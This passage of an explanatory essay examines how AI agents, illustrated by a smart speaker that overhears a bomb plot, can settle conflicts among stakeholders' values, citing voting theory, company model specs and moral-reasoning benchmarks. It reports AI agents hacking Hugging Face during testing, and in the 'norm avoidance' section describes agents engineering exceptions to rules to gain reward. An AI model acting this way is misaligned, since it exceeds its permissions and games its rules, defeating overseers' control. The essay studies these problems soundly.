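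Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their credences in either of these ways, or that agents should. Their more general point is that an agent should rely less on predictions it cannot make well, and this does not depend on the formula.

### Agreeing on principles through a fair process

Voting and weighting take people's views as they are. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI systems should instead follow principles that people choose through a process fair to all of them. People who disagree about values may still accept a fair process, which gives them a reason to accept its results. The idea comes from political philosophers such as John Rawls, who asked how a society could justify its rules to citizens with very different beliefs.

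Rawls's best-known test is to imagine people choosing rules without knowing what position they will occupy. In the case of the smart speaker, they would not know whether they would be the account holder, the teenage daughter, a guest or a passenger at the station that someone plans to bomb. They would probably reject a speaker that reports every suspicious remark, and also one that does not report a bomb plot. The manufacturer's wish to collect more data would count for little unless the manufacturer could give the others a reason to agree.

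The test is less useful for setting a precise threshold, because people can disagree about the number without either side being obviously unfair. A cautious person might want the speaker to report a threat that has a 1% chance of being real, while someone who fears false accusations might insist on 50%.

#### Evidence from deliberation

Real people can discuss principles instead of imagining a choice, and language models can help them. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments in which a model wrote group statements for small groups in Britain discussing divisive political questions. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

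This is encouraging, but a statement that everyone endorses may still be too vague for a machine to follow. A family could agree that "privacy matters, but lives come first" and still disagree about every recording. Endorsing a statement also has few consequences for participants, whereas a household has to live with what its smart speaker does.

A discussion can help even if it does not end in agreement, because it may bring about a condition, described by List and Pettit, under which majority voting never produces contradictory answers. The condition is that people can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side and everyone who says no stands on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle.

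In the vote on the threat, the law accepted both premises, the household accepted only that the threat was credible, and the manufacturer accepted only that it was grave. The three therefore could not be ranked from most to least alarmed on both premises. Suppose a discussion convinces the manufacturer that the threat is not grave, so that it now rejects both premises. The stakeholders can then be ranked, with the law most alarmed, the household next and the manufacturer least. The majority agrees with the household that the threat is credible but not grave, and that the speaker should not report it. These majority judgments are consistent, even though the stakeholders still disagree.

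Discussion may not have this effect. List and Pettit mention Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation, in which like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other. A consistent majority can also be wrong. If the threat was real, the discussion has made the speaker less likely to report it.

### Whether combining views avoids moral choices

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory should guide how developers handle disagreement in human feedback. Developers can use the theory to compare voting rules by properties such as strategy-proofness, which means that nobody gains by lying, and independence of clones, which means that adding near-copies of an option does not change the result. Independence of clones matters for language models because they can easily produce fifty versions of the same answer.

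In an earlier paper that Noothigattu and colleagues quote, Conitzer and others also suggested that combining many people's moral views could produce a better system than one person's views would, because individual mistakes would cancel out. This is plausible if people make unrelated mistakes about a question with a right answer. Combining views does not help with the daughter who wants privacy from her parents, because her view is not a random error.

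Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views moves the moral choices elsewhere without removing them. They add that a designer can hide those choices inside a trained model, where nobody thinks to question them. (Seth Baum, a different author, made much the same argument about standing, measurement and aggregation.)

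The method used to combine judgments can change which options are permissible. For example, a program might have to decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Removing it protects a naked child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it preserves the document and gives the public access to an image in the public domain, but fails to protect the child's dignity. Keeping the post has two considerations in its favour and one against, while removing it has one on each side. If an option needs two favourable considerations, only keeping the post is permissible. If a single unfavourable consideration rules an option out, neither is permissible. Stakeholders could agree on every consideration and still need to choose between these rules.

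Social choice theory does not settle that choice either. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable requirements, so the designer has to decide which one to give up. One requirement is that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third, which the Borda count violated when staying silent changed the winner.

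Baum and Slavkovik also question whether a procedure should always ignore who is voting. They give the example of letting someone choose first at lunch on their birthday. They also draw on Amartya Sen's idea that some decisions belong to particular people. If someone wants their own phone to block nude images, the majority's view of nudity is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, the daughter could have the final say over ordinary recordings from her bedroom. It would be much harder to justify giving anyone in the household the final say over a plot to kill strangers. Sen proved that even a limited right to decide personal matters can conflict with the Pareto principle.

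The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Baum and Slavkovik do not want to abandon social choice, and they agree with Conitzer and colleagues that developers often combine preferences without paying attention to how they do it. Their criticism holds against anyone who presents a voting rule as morally neutral, but it is not a reason to prefer a designer's private judgment, which involves the same choices and consults fewer people.

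The stakeholders may also find it easier to agree in advance whether to vote on premises or conclusions than to agree later whether to report the daughter's friend, because they do not yet know whom the procedure will favour. This works only if they cannot predict whom it will favour. A manufacturer with data from millions of speakers could probably predict how most households will vote, and argue for whichever procedure suits it.

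## What the agent should do when disagreement remains

Even a fair procedure can end without an answer. The Jiminy's ranking of stakeholders cannot settle a conflict between two arguments that both come from the household, a group that requires unanimity may fail to reach a view, and weighted votes can tie. Suppose this happens after the smart speaker has recorded a real plot to bomb a railway station. No option is acceptable to the law, the household and the manufacturer alike, but the plotters will carry out the attack unless somebody stops them.

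The designer can have the speaker do one of six things:

- refrain from acting;
- follow a fixed order of authority, such as the manufacturer above the household;
- ask a person;
- take a step that someone can undo, such as saving the recording for a day without sending it;
- choose the least objectionable act, for example the one that minimises the largest loss to any stakeholder;
- negotiate a compromise between the stakeholders.

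Most designs will need more than one of these, because a person may not reply and a negotiation may fail.

### Refraining is also a choice

For the speaker, doing nothing could mean at least three things: it could keep recording (its default), stop recording, or delete what it has. In all three cases the police hear nothing. But the manufacturer would prefer the recording to continue, and the daughter who wants privacy would prefer deletion, so doing nothing is not neutral. Whoever programmed the device chose among these options.

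A serious argument for refraining starts from the view, held by many people, that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A mistaken report could bring armed police to a family's door, and the speaker would have caused that harm. If the speaker stays silent about a real plot, the passengers at the station are no worse off than if the household had never bought the speaker.

This argument works best for a device that nobody relies on. If people know that smart speakers report threats, they may become less watchful, and then a speaker's silence does leave the passengers worse off. Other agents can do harm by stopping. A car that stops on a level crossing endangers the people inside, and a care robot that stops while helping someone down the stairs could make that person fall.

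Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for its own models, makes a version of refraining a general rule. A model that can complete a task only by breaking a rule should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. The head of Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman, linked the urgency of the subject to an incident in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, as reported in Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. The hack happened during testing, so very little would have been lost if the agents had failed their task.

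The rule is less helpful when failing a task also breaks a rule. If the household has told the speaker both to protect privacy and to report grave threats, the speaker will fail at one of these whatever it does.

### Following a fixed order of authority

A fixed order of priority determines whose instructions prevail in any dispute. Unlike the Jiminy's ranking rules, it does not change with the context. An agent can apply it instantly, everyone can learn it in advance, and it works even if the parties agree on nothing else. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have each published such an order for their language models.

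Under OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026, the company sets the limits, developers who build products with its models direct them within those limits, and users direct them within the limits set by both, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). But users can override some of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level. The safety rules prevail over a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request that the model make fun of them generally prevails over the policy against abuse, because that policy has a lower level.

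The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the October revision left this order fundamentally unchanged. Only the Model Spec itself can contain rules at the highest level, called root. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and even implicit signs of what a user wants are enough to override guidelines.

Microsoft's draft code takes priority over the policies of the operator (the organisation running the model), which take priority over the user's instructions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists two groups of rules that neither operators nor users can override. The Absolute Constraints forbid models from helping with harms such as weapons of mass destruction, child abuse and unlawful surveillance of civilians. Under the Human Control Requirements, models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown.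 Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code and plans to start using a revised version in 2027.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is looser. Under it, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but this is not a strict hierarchy. Users keep some protections that an operator cannot remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses some of Claude's trust. This fits thezvi's broader comparison, in which OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

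If the speaker ran on one of these models, the manufacturer would be the developer or operator and the household would be the user. Under OpenAI's or Microsoft's order, the manufacturer's wish to collect data would outrank the household's wish for privacy, unless a rule at the top protected privacy, as Microsoft's ban on unlawful surveillance might. The law would count only through the rules the AI company wrote.

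Microsoft's draft also forbids models from setting their own goals. A speaker that called the police without being told to would probably break this rule. The manufacturer or the household would have to authorise reports in advance, so they would have to settle their disagreement before the speaker picks up anything.

The companies have an interest in putting their own documents at the top. They also have a good reason, since people will hold them responsible for what their models do, and the documents contain limits that protect users from developers. Microsoft opened its draft to public comment for six weeks, but putting a company's document first still comes close to letting one stakeholder decide, which Liao and colleagues rejected for the speaker.

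A more practical weakness is that these orders rank roles rather than people. The mother and daughter who disagree about bedroom recordings are both users, so an order that puts users below developers does not help the speaker choose between them. Nor does it settle conflicts between rules at the same level. Microsoft acknowledges that many of the behaviours it wants can be in tension, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

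#### People who give no instructions

Passengers at the station and a guest in the living room give the speaker no instructions, so they have no rank in any of these orders. The three companies protect such people through the content of their rules.

One of the five values in OpenAI's revised Model Spec is care, which extends to people affected by the model's work. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives examples. A user wants a birthday invitation for their friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. ChatGPT should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning that he is sober. Another user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and it learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, and should instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to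 pay.

OpenAI has also weakened one rule that could protect outsiders. It moved the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it, even though the side effects may fall on someone else. Other root-level rules still apply, but thezvi regrets the change despite mentioning an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference.

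Microsoft's draft has models weigh the risk of enabling harm against the risk of refusing a legitimate request. They should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect, and how directly the request contributes to it. The passengers count in this calculation although they cannot take part in it. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards people it does not work for. For instance, if Claude negotiates for a user, it should treat the other side decently without representing that side's interests.

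Most of these protections restrict what a model may do to outsiders, but they are less clear about what it must do to help them. Leo is safe as long as ChatGPT keeps his secret. The passengers, however, need the speaker to reveal a secret, and a speaker who obeyed every rule against lying and exposing secrets could still let the bomb go off.

### Asking a person

When the speaker cannot settle a disagreement, a person often can in seconds. OpenAI wants its models to ask when an instruction may no longer reflect what the user wants. In one of its examples, a user has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask the user once to confirm, and place the order if they do. If the user orders cupcakes for their child's class, it should not ask.

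OpenAI also warns models not to treat a prediction about the user as the user's decision. The speaker may be able to predict with 95% accuracy that the household would agree to a report, but the household has not yet agreed. Microsoft plans a related test of whether a model declines to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user.

Deciding whom to ask is difficult. If the mother and daughter disagree and the speaker asks the mother, it has in effect ranked her above her daughter. The person it asks may also be one of the plotters. And if the speaker asks about every crime drama, the family will soon learn to tap "ignore" without reading the question.

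Asking also takes time. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, consider how much time an agent can take. In their hypothetical case, a care robot reminds someone to take medication and the person refuses. The person may come to harm if the robot respects the refusal, but the robot can prevent that harm only by overriding the person's choice.

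Townsend and colleagues set out the decision on a "decision ladder", a diagram used in psychology to separate automatic responses, rule-following and deliberation. The robot detects the refusal and looks up the facts, which needs only simple responses and rules. Deciding which principle matters more takes deliberation, so they reserve that step for people, who do it in advance. The result is four rules:

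| Medication | Circumstances | What the robot does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as an asthma inhaler | High urgency | Administers it and calls support immediately |
| Critical, such as an antibiotic | Moderate or low urgency | Waits two hours, then administers it and calls support |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Fewer than 10 refusals in a row | Does not administer it, and counts the refusal |
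| Not critical | 10 refusals in a row | Calls support and restarts the count |

Whether the medication is critical determines which principle prevails in the end, while the refusal holds for a period that depends on urgency. A person who refuses an antibiotic has two hours to change their mind or talk to someone, but a person who refuses an inhaler has no time.

The rules changed slightly when the researchers translated them into code. Under the written rules, the robot waits if the urgency is moderate or low, but the code applies the two-hour limit only if the urgency is low, so the robot has to administer a moderately urgent antibiotic within a minute. The code also requires the robot to act within two hours, not after two hours, so a robot that ignored the refusal and gave the antibiotic at once would comply. Both mistakes shorten the time for which the robot has to respect the person's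 choice.

A more basic objection to the rules for critical medication is that a robot following them could treat someone unlawfully. In English law, an adult with mental capacity may refuse treatment even if the refusal is likely to be fatal. The rules would need a further condition about capacity, and Townsend and colleagues do mention that real cases may require assessing the user's cognitive state.

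Townsend and colleagues do not claim that their four rules are morally correct. They say preventing harm should not always come before autonomy, because the harm may be minor and the interference grave. They want stakeholders to set the priorities, but leave collecting stakeholders' views to future work. They count patients as stakeholders at one point but later list only professionals such as doctors, nurses and carers, so it is unclear whether patients would have a say. Leaving them out would be strange, because the dispute is about whether patients' refusals count.

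The same design would work fairly well for the speaker. If the plotters say they will act tonight, it reports the plot immediately and tells the household at the same time. If they mention a date three weeks away, it can spend a few hours trying to reach someone before reporting it.

### Taking a step that can be undone

While the speaker waits for an answer, it can save an encrypted copy of the recording that nobody can open for 24 hours. The household can still have the copy deleted, and the police can still get it. Sending or erasing the recording immediately would remove one of those options. A reversible step is especially useful when the stakeholders disagree about the facts, since new information may end the dispute.

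How reversible a step is depends on who is affected. A parent who listens to a recording and then deletes it still knows what the daughter said. The daughter may also object to the saved copy itself, because she didn't want to be recorded. Waiting is reversible only until the bomb goes off. An operator can cancel a call to the police, though probably not once officers are at the door.

Stopping an action is different from undoing it. In one of Microsoft's planned tests, a user interrupts a file transfer. The model should stop, but it should not reverse completed steps unless someone asks. This is sensible because undoing something is a further act, which may do new damage. Suppose the household tells the speaker to stop while it is sending the police three recordings, and one has already arrived. The speaker should not send the other two. Asking the police to delete the first one would be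 a separate decision, and the law might forbid it.

### Choosing the least objectionable act

If the speaker has to choose between imperfect options, it can compare how much each stakeholder would lose. Suppose the stakeholders' losses, on a scale from 0 to 10, are as follows, where $t$ is the number of minutes the speaker waits for an answer:

| | Law | Household | Manufacturer | Largest loss | Total loss |
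|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report at once | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Stay silent | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Ask first | $3+t$ | 2 | 2 | $3+t$ | $7+t$ |

One rule is to minimise the largest loss. Under this rule, asking is better than reporting when $3 + t < 8$, so the speaker should ask if it expects an answer in less than five minutes. At five minutes the two options tie, and beyond that it should report.

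Another rule is to minimise the total loss. Under this rule, asking is better only when $7 + t < 10$, so the wait must be under three minutes. For longer waits, reporting and silence tie at 10, so the speaker cannot use this rule to choose between them.

The rules lead to different choices when an answer would take between three and five minutes. At four minutes, asking gives the law a loss of 7, which is still less than the 8 the household would lose from a report. But the total loss from asking is 11, more than from either alternative. Someone who thinks no stakeholder should have to bear a very large loss will want the speaker to ask, while someone who cares about the overall damage will not.

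An agent that minimises the largest loss can justify its choice to whoever loses most, since every alternative would have left someone with a loss at least as large. But everyone else's losses have no effect on the choice, so the agent would choose an option that gives each of three stakeholders a loss of 7 over one that gives a single stakeholder a loss of 8 and the others none.

#### What the numbers assume

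Like expected choiceworthiness, both rules assume that a point means the same loss for every stakeholder. Suppose the household had used a scale from 0 to 20 and doubled its numbers. It would then lose 16 points from reporting and 4 from asking. Minimising the largest loss would favour asking for up to six minutes, and minimising the total loss would favour it for up to one. Beyond its limit, each rule would favour silence, although nobody's opinion had changed.

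These results also depend on asking being fairly safe. If there is a 50% chance that the person who answers is one of the plotters, and the law then loses 9 instead of 3, its average loss from asking is 6 before any delay. Minimising the largest loss now allows only two minutes for asking. Minimising the total loss allows none, because the total loss from asking is already 10 before any delay, the same as for the other two options.

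The assumption that delay adds a steady 1 point of harm a minute is probably wrong too. A five-minute delay hardly matters if a plot is planned for next month, but if it is planned for half past six, the harm rises sharply at that time.

The table also treats a late report as no worse than an early one. Suppose instead that every minute of delay adds 1 point to the law's loss, even if the speaker then reports. If the speaker minimises the largest loss, it still asks for up to five minutes and then reports. If it minimises the total loss, it would, oddly, stay silent about a bomb plot because it had spent three minutes asking about it without getting an answer. By then, reporting would bring a total loss of 13, while silence would still bring 10.

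Finally, the numbers depend on whose losses the table includes, and it leaves out the passengers at the station. Suppose they lose nothing from a report, 10 from silence and 4 from asking, and that their loss from asking also rises by 1 a minute. Reporting still has a total of 10, but asking now starts at 11, so the speaker that minimises the total reports at once. The speaker that minimises the largest loss asks for up to four minutes. A designer could object that the law's losses already cover harm to the passengers, so adding them counts their lives twice. That depends on what the law's 9 points for silence stood for, which the table does not record.

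### Negotiating a compromise

All the options so far take the stakeholders' positions as fixed. If each stakeholder has a program that stores their preferences, the programs can instead look for a compromise when a dispute comes up. In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) built such a system for robots that act on behalf of different people.

They follow the philosopher Luciano Floridi in dividing ethics into hard and soft. Hard ethics covers rules set by higher authorities, which the robots have to obey. Soft ethics covers each person's own preferences, which the robots may negotiate about. The robots would therefore never negotiate about the law's firm requirements.

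In their example, two robots push wheelchairs through an airport. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg. Bob is elderly and late for his flight. Suppose both robots reach the only lift at the same moment. The system works roughly like this:

1. Beforehand, each passenger uses an app to grade how willing they are to behave in certain ways in a given setting, for instance to give way to elderly people at an airport.
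2. At the airport, each passenger tells the robot what currently applies to them, such as being injured or elderly.
3. The robots notice through their sensors that they both need something that only one of them can use.
4. They exchange offers, which they judge by their passengers' grades and circumstances.
5. If they agree, one robot takes the lift and the other changes its plan.

If Alice gave a high grade to helping elderly people, her robot has a reason to let Bob go first. Her grades might be different at a hospital, so the same robots could reach a different agreement there. The robots negotiate about tasks that passengers understand, such as taking the lift, rather than movements such as raising an arm to press the button.

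Memon and colleagues tested the system on pairs of real robots. The robots reached an agreement in more than 73% of the scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a lift and for most decisions a speaker would face.

The agreement rate is harder to interpret because it depends on how far apart the preferences in the tests were. Two people who both insist on going first should not expect their robots to agree. A higher rate would not necessarily be better, since robots could always agree by ignoring their users. But a designer still needs another method for the cases where robots disagree, which could be as many as one in four.

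An agreement may also be unfair to people outside it, such as a passenger without a robot who is waiting for the same lift and has no part in the negotiation. The robots rely on what their passengers tell them, so someone who falsely claims to be in a hurry could gain an advantage. The system also treats moral preferences as soft constraints, so a person who thinks an act is simply wrong can give it an extreme grade but cannot veto it.

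Memon and colleagues designed the system for disputes over shared resources, where the loser can usually have a turn later. That isn't possible when the dispute is over whether to report a bomb plot, but the speaker's stakeholders could still negotiate about how to report it. For example, the household might accept a report if the manufacturer agreed to delete all its other recordings within a week.

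How much each side concedes will depend on what happens if they fail to agree, as the losses in the earlier table show. If the speaker would then stay silent, the household loses nothing by rejecting every proposal, whereas it would lose 2 if the speaker asked first. If the speaker would report the plot, the law has no reason to accept anything less. If the speaker would toss a coin between reporting and silence, the law would lose 4.5 on average and the household 4, so both would rather have the speaker ask first if it can get an answer within a minute. Only the manufacturer would have a reason to hold out, because it would lose 2 from asking and an average of 1.5 from the coin toss.

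## Testing the shared base and revising it

With a fallback for disputes that nothing else settles, the smart speaker can act in every situation, but some of its actions may still be wrong. It handles the play rehearsal correctly, but this proves little, because somebody adjusted the norms until it did. The speaker also has to behave acceptably in cases its authors have never seen.

### What a test has to show

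Someone who did not write the norms should collect the test cases and keep them secret until the norms are final. *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas for testing language models, has a private half for this reason.

Each stakeholder should then judge the speaker's acts separately, by asking whether they can accept each act as a result of the procedure they agreed to. The test shouldn't require everyone to like the act, because somebody loses in every real dilemma and the speaker would always fail. For example, the household may regret that the speaker sent the police a recording of a bomb plot but still accept that it did. If the speaker had sent every recording in the house, the household would have good reason to call the act unacceptable.

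Suppose the speaker commits no unacceptable act in 300 independent cases. If its true rate of unacceptable acts is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%. That may not be good enough, because if a million speakers each meet one such case a year, a 1% rate means 10,000 unacceptable acts a year.

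The bound also holds only for cases like those tested. If just 30 of the 300 involve threats, the bound for threats is about 9.5%. If the speaker fails a case, the designer can't claim the 1% bound by correcting the norms and running the same 300 cases again, because the authors have already seen them.

Averages can hide a different problem. Suppose 90% of all ratings approve of what the speaker did. This is consistent with a fifth of the raters approving only 60% of the time, if the rest approve 97.5% of the time:

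$$0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 97.5\% = 90\%.$$

If that fifth consists of teenagers, the speaker works well for parents and badly for their children. The designer should report approval for each group and set a minimum that every group must meet. This requires recording who the raters are and having enough of them in each group.

### How models judge cases that divide people

If the speaker relies on a language model, the designer needs to know how the model handles questions on which people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. There were 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. The researchers reworded the dilemmas and dropped any that a model still recognised as coming from the forum. Each model then judged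 each dilemma as many times as people had, and they compared how often people and models found the behaviour acceptable.

The two shares differed by an average of 25 percentage points for OpenAI's models, the best single models, and 22 points for a panel of several models. The models came close to people when people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the difference rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the panel. In those cases, even the best models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

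Chance explains only some of this, since two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average, far less than 30. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports the same pattern when models allocate donor kidneys. They can look aligned in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones. Russo and colleagues tested models such as o1 and o3-mini, so current models may do better.

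The speaker needs to detect the split but not reproduce it, since it can only do one thing at a time. When there is a split, it should ask a person or follow the stakeholders' procedure for disputes. It can't detect the split using a model that answers "acceptable" every time.

### Testing the reasons as well as the verdict

That comparison tests only verdicts. Russo and colleagues also compared the values that people and models mentioned in their explanations. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

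Reasons matter because a smart speaker can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If it ignores a threat in a film because the television is on, and not because the threat is fictional, it may call the police when it hears actors rehearsing a similar scene.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues asked people and models to judge 500 short cases and, for 300 of them, to choose their reasons from a list. The best models matched the majority verdict 88–89% of the time, but often for different reasons. In one case, someone refuses to pay cash at a toll booth "because I stole this car". All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong.

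The difference between people and models is smaller than this example suggests, because people also disagreed among themselves about which reasons to choose. In cases about duties and excuses, the overlap between the moral principles two people chose was 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.235 between a person and a model.

*MoReBench* tests reasoning more directly. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about the dilemmas should include or avoid, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. The verdict hardly affects the score. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, the two sides scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55). The models tested in 2025 met 81.1% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those on weighing considerations against each other, which a speaker with conflicting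 norms has to do.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that such scores underrate the models. When they asked three leading models to write the criteria themselves, the models' criteria covered 84–89% of the experts' points. They also found that 44% of the experts' sets of criteria broke the benchmark's rule on generality, and rewriting those sets raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

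The second finding is a serious problem for the benchmark. The first is less convincing, because Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, covered 85.7% of the experts' points, a higher share than one of the leading models did. A measure that barely separates Mistral 7B from leading models is probably too lenient. Listing considerations is also easier than using them to make a decision.

Another way to test reasoning is to question it. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, asked nine models about 200 ambiguous dilemmas, then questioned each model on the kind of argument it had used. A model that argued from consequences, for instance, might have to say how likely they were. The models failed at least one criterion in 18.2% of the scored defences. They rarely contradicted themselves and more often hedged under pressure. The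 researchers accept that hedging can be a legitimate concession when the other party has a stake in the decision.

They also compared each model's reasoning before the verdict with the justification it gave afterwards. Depending on the model, the two used different kinds of argument in 20–42% of the dilemmas. Some of these differences may be labelling errors, since a single model classified all the arguments. But a stakeholder should be cautious about accepting a model's explanation as the reason it acted.

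*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related worry, the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. A designer can get around this by inferring the model's reasons from its behaviour. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which found that some models' choices did not match their justifications, recommends pairs of dilemmas in which impressive moral language supports one action and sound logic supports another. For the speaker, one case could have real plotters talking while the television is on, and another could have actors rehearsing while the television is off. If the speaker reports only the actors, it is basing its decision on whether the television is on.

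### Agents that create their own exceptions

Tests of single decisions can miss a problem that develops over several steps. An agent can arrange circumstances so that a norm no longer applies, and then do what the norm would have forbidden. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. His simulated taxi waited until evening so that it could drive faster. He compares norm avoidance to adopting a dog during a Covid-19 lockdown to get around the restrictions on going outside.

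Suppose the speaker may record without permission only when it hears a possible threat, and is rewarded for collecting data. It could suggest a murder-mystery game and record everything the family says. The rule would permit each recording, even though the exception exists to save lives.

Under Alcaraz's definition, using an exception to a norm counts as avoidance unless the agent has an excuse. There are two:

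- Something other than the agent triggered the exception, and the agent had no way to reach its goal while following the norm.
- The agent triggered the exception while properly pursuing one of its goals, and could not have reached that goal otherwise.

His formal wording seems to require both excuses, but either one is enough in his examples. In one, a car may drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the only road, even though only the first excuse applies.

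His remedy ranks what the agent cares about and puts reward last. In its fullest version, the agent chooses actions in this order of priority:

1. Commit as few outright violations as possible.
2. Avoid using exceptions that it triggered itself without a legitimate goal.
3. Reach as many goals as possible.
4. Follow norms even when an exception applies.
5. Earn as much reward as possible.

The agent counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have.

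Alcaraz tried this on six small test cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it can make itself late by waiting for extra passengers and then speed. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case. A simple version of the remedy, without the third and fourth priorities, behaved correctly in four. Adding those priorities raised this to five, and the full version was correct in all six. The last improvement depends on a moral judgment. An agent that gives energy to its neighbours gains permission to buy more from the national grid, and Alcaraz thinks it should be free to use that permission. He accepts that others may prefer the stricter version.

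The perfect score is weak evidence about real devices. Alcaraz built the six cases from the distinctions in his definition, so the result mainly confirms that the program follows the definition. The remedy also doesn't cover agents that create exceptions for each other, such as a television that plays thrillers so that the speaker can record.

A designer can look for norm avoidance by counting how often each exception applies. If possible threats become more common once the speaker can suggest games, the speaker may be causing them.

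### Explaining a decision to someone who lost

Suppose the speaker reports a real plot and the daughter, who wanted the recording kept private, asks why. Liao and colleagues follow research in social science which holds that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. In their example, the Jiminy can answer by tracing the arguments:

1. **What she wanted:** the speaker collects user data, so it should protect its users' privacy.
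2. **What defeated her argument:** the manufacturer made the speaker, so it should comply with the law, which counts against protecting privacy in this example.
3. **What decided the matter:** when there is a threat, the law ranks above the household. Without this rule, her argument and the law's would have defeated each other.
4. **What followed:** only the privacy argument stood against reporting the threat, so the speaker reported it.

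The explanation can also include what would have changed the result. In this case, privacy would have prevailed if the speaker had established that there was no threat. From this, the daughter knows she can challenge the finding of a threat.

This explanation is accurate but strange. Most people would expect the speaker to have reported the plot because lives were at risk, not because complying with the law counts against protecting privacy. The designer should correct that doubtful entry in the list of contraries rather than write a more appealing explanation. Tracing decisions that went against stakeholders is a good way to find such mistakes.

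The trace consists of the steps that produced the decision, unlike a language model's justification. However, the trace starts from the finding that there was a threat. If that finding came from a language model, the daughter should also be able to see the transcript the model classified.

The speaker may have to delay its explanation, because an immediate one could warn the plotters. It should save a copy of the norms as they stood at the time, since someone may change them before she asks.

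### Adding, changing and withdrawing norms

A failed test, a successful complaint or a new owner can all make it necessary to change the norms. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, present a method for working out what one person currently permits from everything she has said so far. Their example is a woman called Karli, whose wishes about her medical records change as she marries and has children:

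| Earlier statement | Later statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records | You may tell my husband about my prescriptions | The ban stands, with an exception for her husband |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Do not share my medical records | The ban cancels the earlier instruction |
| You may share my medical records | Do not tell my husband about my prescriptions | The permission stands, with an exception for her husband |
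| You may share my medical records | Do not upset my husband | The agent may share them unless this would upset him |

In the last two rows, the result is the same if Karli makes the statements in the opposite order. The second row is riskier, because she may have forgotten about her children. A careful agent would ask before cancelling a specific instruction.

The agent keeps every statement as she made it and checks what is currently permissible before it acts on a plan. Olson and colleagues built a chatbot, SocialBot, that does this for information about people's likes and dislikes. It refuses to share the information unless someone has permitted it. They tested it on 1,536 artificial dialogues, each with two statements about privacy and a question from another person, and it answered all of them correctly. The earlier formula would put the error rate below about 0.2%. But the researchers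 generated the dialogues to cover every combination of conflict they had defined, so the bound does not apply to the less tidy things people say at home.

SocialBot has two limits that matter for the speaker. It treats an obligation only as a permission, so "you must report threats" would allow the speaker to report a plot but not require it to. SocialBot also handles only one person's norms at a time, like the researchers' earlier method.

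Withdrawing a norm is different from stating the opposite. If the daughter says "you may share my recordings", the speaker may share them. If she only withdraws her ban, the default applies, and under SocialBot's default the recordings stay private. The designer needs a separate command for each.

### Who approves a change and what to test again

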